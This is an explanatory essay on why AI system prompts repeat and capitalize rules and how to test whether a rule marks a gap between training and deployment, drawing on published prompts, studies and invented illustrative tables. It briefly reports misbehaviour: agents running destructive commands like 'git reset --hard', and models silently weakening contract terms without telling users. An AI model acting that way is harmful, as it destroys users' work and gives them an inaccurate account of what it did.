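A prompt can repeat a rule because different people wrote its tool descriptions. Suppose seven engineers are each responsible for one tool, and each adds a sentence saying that the model can make several calls at once. Each description needs the sentence because the model might receive that tool without the others. A session then contains one copy for each tool loaded, even though no engineer meant to emphasize the point. Claude Code's seven copies of such a line may have arisen in a similar way.

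If a rule is repeated because the prompt was assembled from separate sections, the copies should have nearly the same wording and an equally calm tone, and each should sit in a section that makes sense alone. Each copy should also disappear when the user turns off the feature it belongs to. The six statements of the quotation limit don't fit this well. They are all in the search instructions, they vary in form, and one section refers back to another, so its writer knew about the earlier copy. Assembly better explains why the posted Fable 5 prompt prohibits copyrighted characters twice, once for the tool that finds images and once for the tool that draws them.

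Several teams can also edit the same prompt without coordinating. *Well-intentioned entropy*, an essay about the Claude 4 prompt, compares it to a software planning template at the essayist's former workplace, which grew to forty pages because people added an item whenever something went wrong. The essayist suspects, without inside knowledge, that different teams make overlapping changes to Claude's prompt too. That would explain why the prompt contains repeated instructions both to be concise and to be thorough.

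### Leftovers and prompt debt

An author may add a rule to fix a fault in one model, and the company may later switch to a better model that doesn't have the fault. The rule stays because nobody knows what would happen without it. Breunig calls the accumulated burden of such rules "prompt debt", after technical debt, the programmers' term for shortcuts that make later work harder.

1. Changes become slower. A new line may weaken an old one that worked yesterday, so authors grow afraid to touch the prompt.
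2. Colleagues can't help. In Breunig's example, O'Reilly has written a prompt full of rules and threats, and Breunig can't tell why they are there, but the prompt works, so he leaves it alone.
3. The company can't easily change models. Its patches suit the quirks of one model and may fail, or do harm, with the next.

Unnecessary rules stay in prompts mainly because deleting a rule is riskier than keeping it. Deleting one that still matters causes a visible failure that can be traced to whoever removed it, while keeping a useless one costs a fraction of a cent per call. An author who inherits the prompt therefore has little reason to experiment, especially without tests that would reveal a mistake.

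Evidence for the third cost comes from the monitoring company Datadog, whose *State of AI Engineering* draws on records from more than a thousand customers. In March 2026, GPT-4o was still the most common model in their request traces, and 22% of organizations used it, about as many as used the much newer GPT-5.4. Several large companies that run models for others have also told Breunig that GPT-4o and models of a similar age can account for more than half of all calls.

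Those figures don't show why old models remain in use. A feature that sorts support tickets may work well enough on GPT-4o, and changing it would take time for little gain. Datadog's customers do try new models: Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 17% of organizations in its first month, and more than 70% use at least three models. They seem to add new models for new work and leave existing work on the old ones. More directly, a Berkeley-led study that Breunig cites found that enterprises stay on older models because newer ones break their existing agents.

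Leftovers are patches for an older model that stay in the prompt after the model changes. A company that stays on GPT-4o has none in this strict sense, because its patches still match the model. When Anthropic moved Claude Code to Sonnet 4.5, it deleted 26 of the system prompt's 188 lines and 88 of the 869 lines about tools, according to *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes*, so almost nine lines in ten remained. Many of them were surely still useful, but probably not all of them were, since Anthropic later removed most of the prompt for newer models without measurable harm to its coding results.

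That cut did not reach every model. Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting* reports captured prompts in which Claude Code gives its most capable models a shorter version. For Opus, the prompt shrank from 2,686 words to 830, or 514 with the memory feature off. Someone who extracts the prompt while running a smaller model may therefore find rules that Anthropic has already judged unnecessary for its most capable models.

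Leftover instructions can also make a model's output worse. In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, Breunig (2026) describes how the writer Mike Taylor got terrible slides from Fable with his existing presentation instructions, and much better ones after deleting a good part of them. Breunig suspects that newer models follow such instructions more literally. Anthropic made a similar change to its own rule about how many searches to run. The Fable 5 version gave a number for each level of difficulty, then repeated some of the numbers in different words. The Fable 5.1 version is a single sentence telling the model to make as many tool calls as it needs and no more. If Breunig is right, the repetition had become a problem because the model followed it too literally.

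The main clue that a rule is left over from an earlier model is its age. A rule is a good candidate if it appears word for word in the prompts of several earlier models and addresses a fault that only the earliest one is known to have had. People inside the company can see more, and Breunig suggests that they look for prompts that nobody has edited for a year or that only one person is allowed to edit.

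### Habit and copying

Some authors repeat and capitalize rules because they have seen others do it. *I Found the Leaked Fable 5 System Prompt* (2026) gives readers the exact rules that a newsletter writer copied from Anthropic's prompt into his instructions for an assistant called NOVA. Anthropic may have had good evidence for those rules, but if it tested them, it did so in its own product. Anyone who later found them in NOVA's instructions and concluded that NOVA's model had resisted them would be mistaken. The obvious sign of copying is matching wording, such as the sentence about parallel calls that Cursor shares with Anthropic's guide.

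Authors also follow outdated advice. Anthropic lists "Repeat yourself" among former best practices that it now calls myths. A developer who learned from the old advice may still state every important rule twice before seeing whether the model breaks it.

Capitals carry little information when an author capitalizes almost everything. In the posted Fable 5 prompt, CRITICAL introduces both the quotation rules and a list of folders where the model should save its files. No model could know those folders before reading the list, so the capitals there can't be a sign that it was ignoring the instruction. It helps to check how the same author writes about routine matters, such as file names, before treating a capitalized rule as a sign of trouble.

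### House style

Some rules only record a company's preference. Anthropic wants Claude to say that "Claude products" are free of ads, not that "Claude" is, because other companies may build on the model and show ads in their own products. There was no reason for training to favor either phrase, since the distinction depends on a business policy. The posted Fable 5 prompt tells the model to "always refer to" Claude products, while the Opus 4.8 prompt gives the preferred phrase less firmly. The firmer wording is probably the result of a longer draft rather than a response to a model that ignored the rule, since the Fable prompt is wordier throughout its section on products.

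Companies often justify a rule of taste by citing their customers or brand, and another company could reasonably want the opposite. A company can also change its mind about such a rule. Fable 5's prompt prohibited the model from encouraging people to keep talking or thanking them merely for reaching out. Anthropic dropped those rules in Fable 5.1, and Breunig wonders whether they had made conversations end too abruptly or reduced use of the product. If so, their removal reflects Anthropic's priorities more than the model's behavior.

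A rule can also reflect both its writer's taste and a tendency the model learned in training. Anthropic discouraged bullet points several times in Fable 5's prompt, and language models tend to produce a lot of them. Breunig complains that Fable 5 avoided bullets but still wrote in short, curt points, packed into dense paragraphs. He blames this partly on the prompt never explaining what was wrong with bullets. In Fable 5.1, Anthropic allowed lists wherever they help with clarity and kept formatting out of friendly or emotional conversations, explaining that it can seem too formal there.

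## How can one test whether a repeated rule marks a gap between training and deployment?

A gap between training and deployment is a difference between what a model does without a rule and what the deployer wants, so testing for one starts with running the model without the rule.

The size of the gap is the share of relevant requests in which the model does something the deployer doesn't want when the rule is left out of the prompt. Suppose a shop doesn't want its assistant to end replies with offers of further help, but without a rule the assistant does so 80% of the time. The gap is 80% even if one plain sentence would cut the offers to 2%, though in that case the shop needs to state the rule only once.

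Some gaps matter much more than others. The blog Random Chaos reports that the Codex prompt that bans goblins also bans destructive commands such as `git reset --hard`, which discards uncommitted changes. A stray mention of a goblin is harmless, but an agent that discards someone's work is a safety problem. GPT-4o's chatter after producing an image was a product mismatch, since the same habit suited most other uses of ChatGPT.

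Repetition is a poor guide to how serious a problem is, since OpenAI stated even its goblin ban twice. A harmless quirk can also have a worrying cause. OpenAI calls the goblins a powerful example of how rewards can shape a model's behavior in unexpected ways, and a different reward could have encouraged something worse.

### How much evidence is repetition?

An outsider who can't run the model can still estimate how much repetition should count as evidence of a gap. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30% of rules fail when stated once, plainly, and that prompt writers repeat 60% of those rules. Suppose they also repeat 20% of the rules that work, out of caution or habit. For 1,000 rules, this gives the following numbers.

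| | Repeated | Stated once | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement fails | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Plain statement works | 140 | 560 | 700 |
| Total | 320 | 680 | 1,000 |

Of the 320 repeated rules, 180 would fail if stated once. Seeing a rule repeated therefore raises the estimated chance of such a failure from 30% to about 56%. Of the 680 rules stated only once, 120, or about 18%, also fail, so a single calm statement doesn't guarantee that the model obeys.

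The result depends heavily on how often authors repeat rules that already work. If they repeated 60% of those too, the estimate would stay at 30%, because they would repeat working and failing rules equally often. They may come close to that rate for copyright and child safety, where one breach can do serious harm. If authors repeated only 5% of working rules, the estimate would rise to 84%.

The starting figure of 30% is also a guess, though there is some evidence about a related kind of rule. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) checked 2,053 instructions that programmers had written for coding agents against the agents' actual changes to code. The agents followed 54.4% of the instructions in every change where they applied, and never followed 37.3%. Each instruction was checked only about nine times on average, so some of these all-or-nothing results may be due to chance. The agents may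 also have followed some instructions only because they would have done the same thing anyway.

Even the 56% figure doesn't explain why a plain statement fails. If contrary training caused half of all failures, and prompt writers repeated rules equally often whatever the cause, the chance that a repeated rule marks contrary training would be half of 56%, or 28%.

### A test with six prompts

Someone who can run the model can compare six versions of the prompt.

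1. **No rule.** Neutral text of the same length takes its place. As *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out, deleting an instruction also shortens the prompt, which may itself change the result.
2. **One plain rule.**
3. **One emphasized rule.** The words stay the same, but some are in capitals.
4. **A repeated rule.** Two plain copies stand side by side, so that the second copy doesn't also change the rule's position.
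5. **A moved rule.** One plain copy goes just before the user's latest request.
6. **A reworded rule.** A calm paraphrase goes where the original was.

The tester then runs the same prompts on another model. Each version should get the same requests, including some where the rule shouldn't apply, to check for overshoot.

Giampieri (2026), in *Cortex*, describes a tool that automates part of this for Claude Code. It runs programming tasks several times with and without an instruction, alternating between the two so that a change in the service affects both equally. It also checks whether the instruction reached the model. Even with these precautions, success rates differed by 3.3 percentage points when Giampieri measured the same set of instructions twice.

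The version without the rule is essential because a model that would have behaved correctly anyway would otherwise appear to be obeying the rule. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) avoided this problem by telling Claude Code to begin every function with the comment "// @tracked". Without the instruction, the comment appeared in none of 1,669 functions, so McMillan could attribute it to the instruction when it did appear.

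*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) studied defaults on a larger scale. The researchers withheld rules from nine models to see what they did without them, then tested 12 models on 256 rules. The models followed 72.1% to 85.9% of the rules overall, but only 66.1% to 78.6% of those that opposed the usual default. Every model did worse on the opposing rules. The published counts imply that models followed these rules about 12 percentage points less often than the others.

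Models are therefore more likely to break a rule when it opposes their default behavior, but they still followed most such rules. The exact figures are uncertain because Huang and colleagues labeled some defaults by judgment rather than by experiment, and a language model helped decide most of the verdicts. A different judge disagreed with the original on 38% of a sample of 116 verdicts.

### What the patterns mean

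The table gives invented compliance rates for four causes, as if each version had been run 100 times. The fading-attention column assumes a long conversation with the rule at the beginning.

| Version | Contrary tendency | Fading attention | Contradictory rule | Needless rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 5% | 50% | 4% | 97% |
| One plain rule | 38% | 62% | 45% | 98% |
| One emphasized rule | 50% | 65% | 57% | 98% |
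| Repeated rule | 48% | 66% | 56% | 99% |
| Moved rule | 42% | 92% | 60% | 97% |
| Reworded rule | 37% | 60% | 44% | 98% |
| One plain rule, another model | 93% | 68% | 71% | 96% |

If training has given a model a tendency contrary to the rule, the model will rarely behave as desired without the rule and will do so only some of the time with it. Emphasizing or repeating the rule may help somewhat, and a model trained differently may follow it without trouble. If the rule works well only when reworded, the problem is more likely to be the original wording.

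The clearest sign of fading attention is that the model follows the rule much more often when the rule is moved close to the request. Moving it within an instruction file may not be enough. McMillan detected no difference in compliance when the instruction stood at the top, middle or bottom of a 250-line file, or when the file grew from 25 lines to 500. But the odds that Claude Code would include the required comment fell by about 5.6% with each further function it wrote in a session, although the decline was uneven. A tester should therefore also compare early and late replies.

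A contradictory instruction in the prompt can look almost exactly like a contrary tendency in the model, because it also lowers compliance when the tested rule is absent. A tester can tell them apart by deleting the opposing instruction. If compliance with the plain rule then rises from 45% to 95%, the contradiction was lowering it. Finding a contradiction in the prompt isn't enough, because it may have no effect. When McMillan added a second file that prohibited comments like "// @tracked" inside functions, compliance didn't detectably fall.

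A needless rule makes little difference in any version, but it may be needless only for the model under test. One set of instructions built by Giampieri's tool raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate on tasks about a project's conventions by 66.7 points. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, already followed most of the conventions, and the same set raised its rate by only 5.6 points, which could be chance.

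With 100 runs per version, the margin of error is about 9.5 points either way on a rate of 38%, and about 14 points on the difference between 38% and 50%. The apparent 12-point gain from emphasis in the first column could therefore easily be due to chance. The tester would need about 265 runs per version for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of that size. The rise from 62% to 92% after moving the rule is far too large to be due to chance.

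Small samples are least useful for rare failures. If the model never breaks the rule in 100 runs when the rule is left out of the prompt, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. The runs should also cover many different requests, since McMillan found a 26-point difference in compliance between two programming tasks.

Even a clear contrary pattern doesn't prove that training caused it, and Huang and colleagues make no claim about where their models' defaults came from. Another part of the harness could be causing the pattern, which the tester can check by running the model without its usual prompt and tools.

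*Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) used another check on small models, pairing the same input first with the usual instruction and then with one that asked for something different. A model that gives the usual answer both times is probably falling back on what it has learned. Tracing the habit to a particular reward or set of examples still requires training records, as it did in the goblin case.

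### Removing one rule or swapping the whole prompt

OpenAI has published a command that lets the public run part of this test. The command, which appears in its article on the goblins, copies GPT-5.5's instructions from a file on the user's computer, deletes every line containing "goblins", and launches Codex with the rest. The remaining instructions lack the ban but are otherwise almost identical to the original.

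OpenAI offered the command, which removes both copies of the ban, to anyone who wanted to "let the creatures run free", but published no results from it. A user could give Codex the same few hundred tasks with and without the ban and count how often it mentions creatures. To test whether the second copy helps, the user would have to edit the file by hand and leave one copy in.

Comparing Codex's whole prompt with no prompt is less informative, because thousands of other words change along with the goblin ban. *goblin mode 24 hours later* inadvertently illustrates this. When asked whether goblins were good or bad, GPT-5.5 answered "bad" all ten times without a system prompt and "good" all ten times with Codex's. The ban is not an obvious reason for that change, so other parts of the prompt may have caused it.

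Breunig and Sriraman also swapped whole prompts to learn how much a system prompt shapes an agent's work. They kept the model, Claude Opus 4.5, and the harness the same, and ran problems from SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming on realistic projects, once with Claude Code's prompt and once with Codex's. With Claude Code's prompt, the agent tried something, saw what broke and fixed it. With Codex's prompt, it read the documentation first and then tried to write the solution in one attempt.

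Breunig and Sriraman held the model and harness constant, so the prompt is the likely cause of the difference in working style. They report that the pattern persisted over many problems, but they don't give the number of problems or say how often they repeated each one. They changed every instruction at once, so the experiment can't show which one mattered. Every combination of model and prompt solved all the problems in the subset they describe, so the results don't show a difference in success.

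One can look for trained tendencies by keeping the prompt constant and changing the model. In *codex cli vs claude code autonomy*, a developer describes doing this informally with Pi, an open-source harness that gives every model the same short prompt. The developer thinks the difference in autonomy between the two companies' agents comes mainly from post-training rather than from their prompts. Both explanations could be right, since a prompt can change how a model works without removing every difference between models. Running each model with each prompt and counting a specific behavior, such as parallel calls, would show how much the model and the prompt each contribute.

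Anthropic has tested individual lines of the prompt in its commercial product Claude Code. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that Opus 4.7 tended to be verbose, so in April 2026 the company added a rule limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless a task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing had found no harm. After users complained about quality, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt and measured the effects on a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the rule four days after releasing it.

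The model did tend to be verbose, but the rule against verbosity made it somewhat less capable. A test that counted only words would not have detected this decline. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt.

### Gaps that leave no rule behind

A deployer can write a prompt patch only for a fault that someone has noticed. In *The State of Context Engineering*, Breunig retells a case from Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which played an early Pokémon game. A guard in that game wants lemonade, but in a later remake he wants tea. The model had learned about the remake, so it spent many hours looking for tea that the game didn't contain. Nobody would have thought to write a rule against this before watching the model play.

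Prompt authors also can't write a rule against a fault they don't know about. The silent changes to business documents that AlShikh counted could go unnoticed in this way. If a model weakens a contract term without mentioning it and the user never compares the draft with the request, nobody will complain or write a rule against it. Some of the most serious gaps could therefore be missing from prompts entirely, while a conspicuous verbal tic is banned twice.

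Other faults disappear from prompts because companies fix them elsewhere. A deployer who uses constrained decoding doesn't need strong warnings about JSON in the prompt, so the prompt shows no sign of the model's tendency to produce invalid JSON, even though that tendency may remain.

A prompt can't fix some problems. In March 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. But a bug made it delete earlier reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session, so the model became forgetful and repetitive. Telling the model to remember its earlier decisions couldn't have restored text it no longer received. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

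Many prompts are also unavailable to outsiders. Willison notes that Anthropic publishes the prompts for its Claude chat applications, including past versions, but not those for Claude Code or Cowork. Researchers have to extract the unpublished prompts or work without them. If one company's known prompts contain more corrections than another's, it may simply publish more prompts or prefer to fix faults by adding instructions.

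### Choosing a remedy

Retraining is the most direct remedy when a habit is unwanted almost everywhere, as with the goblins. It can remove the tendency, so the deployer no longer has to send a rule with every request. But it is slow, and usually only the model's maker can do it. nilenso adds that training away a coding agent's habits only works if the training environment includes the harness. Otherwise, the model may learn to behave well in a setting unlike the one where people use it.

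Retraining is a less suitable fix for a product mismatch. Training GPT-4o to stop talking in every context might have improved the image tool but made most other conversations worse. OpenAI could instead have changed the harness so that it didn't prompt the model for another reply after an image, provided nothing else was needed from that turn.

The harness can also check whether the model has followed a rule. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) turned written rules for coding agents into programs that block prohibited commands and report violations in the code. If a project prohibits `npm run compile`, the software blocks the command and returns instructions for an alternative. On 300 programming tasks, agents followed 88.3% of the rules with these checks, compared with 67.0% when the rules were only in the prompt.

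*TellOnce* (2026) also compares written rules to software that checks and revises the agent's final output. On one benchmark, violations fell with the software from 49.8% to 34.7% for one model and from 84.7% to 68.8% for Haiku. On another, where the written rules already worked fairly well, the improvement was at most 2.7 points.

Checks work best for rules that a program can check exactly, such as a ban on a particular command. A program can't easily tell whether a comment explains something useful. For rules that depend on the code's purpose, Sharma's system uses a language model, and it issues warnings rather than blocking the change because the model may be wrong.

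When a rule has to stay in the prompt, a deployer can use tests to find a better version of it. In *The Problem is Prompt Debt*, Breunig recommends writing tests that define the desired behavior, then letting software such as DSPy or GEPA search for a prompt that scores well. A company can repeat the search when it changes models instead of keeping fixes written for the old one. Breunig co-founded a company that focuses partly on DSPy, so he has an interest in the approach, but the reasoning doesn't depend on DSPy.

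But a search can miss problems that its tests don't cover. Anthropic's length limit passed weeks of testing before a broader set of tests revealed its harm. Where the deployer puts the chosen text also matters. In Giampieri's experiments, Claude Code loaded some instructions automatically when the agent opened a matching file, while others were in guides that the agent had to choose to open. Of the 18 instructions that the tool kept, 16 loaded automatically. In 198 attempts where newly proposed guides were always available, the agent saw their descriptions but opened none of them. Moving a necessary rule out of a crowded prompt may therefore leave the model without it.

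If the test shows that a rule is unnecessary, the deployer can usually delete it and avoid the cost of extra instructions. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen (2026) found that instruction files for coding agents raised running costs by more than 20% on average without generally improving success. After one project was switched from Haiku to Sonnet, Giampieri's tool marked two of the project's four instructions as removable.

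Automated deletion tests can make mistakes. When Giampieri tested the tool on eight instructions, it gave the expected result for six, but for only two of the four that had been planted with a known right answer. It kept one useless guide, which the agent never opened, because two tasks happened to go worse without it. If a single breach would do serious damage, a deployer may reasonably keep a rule that made no difference in a few hundred runs.
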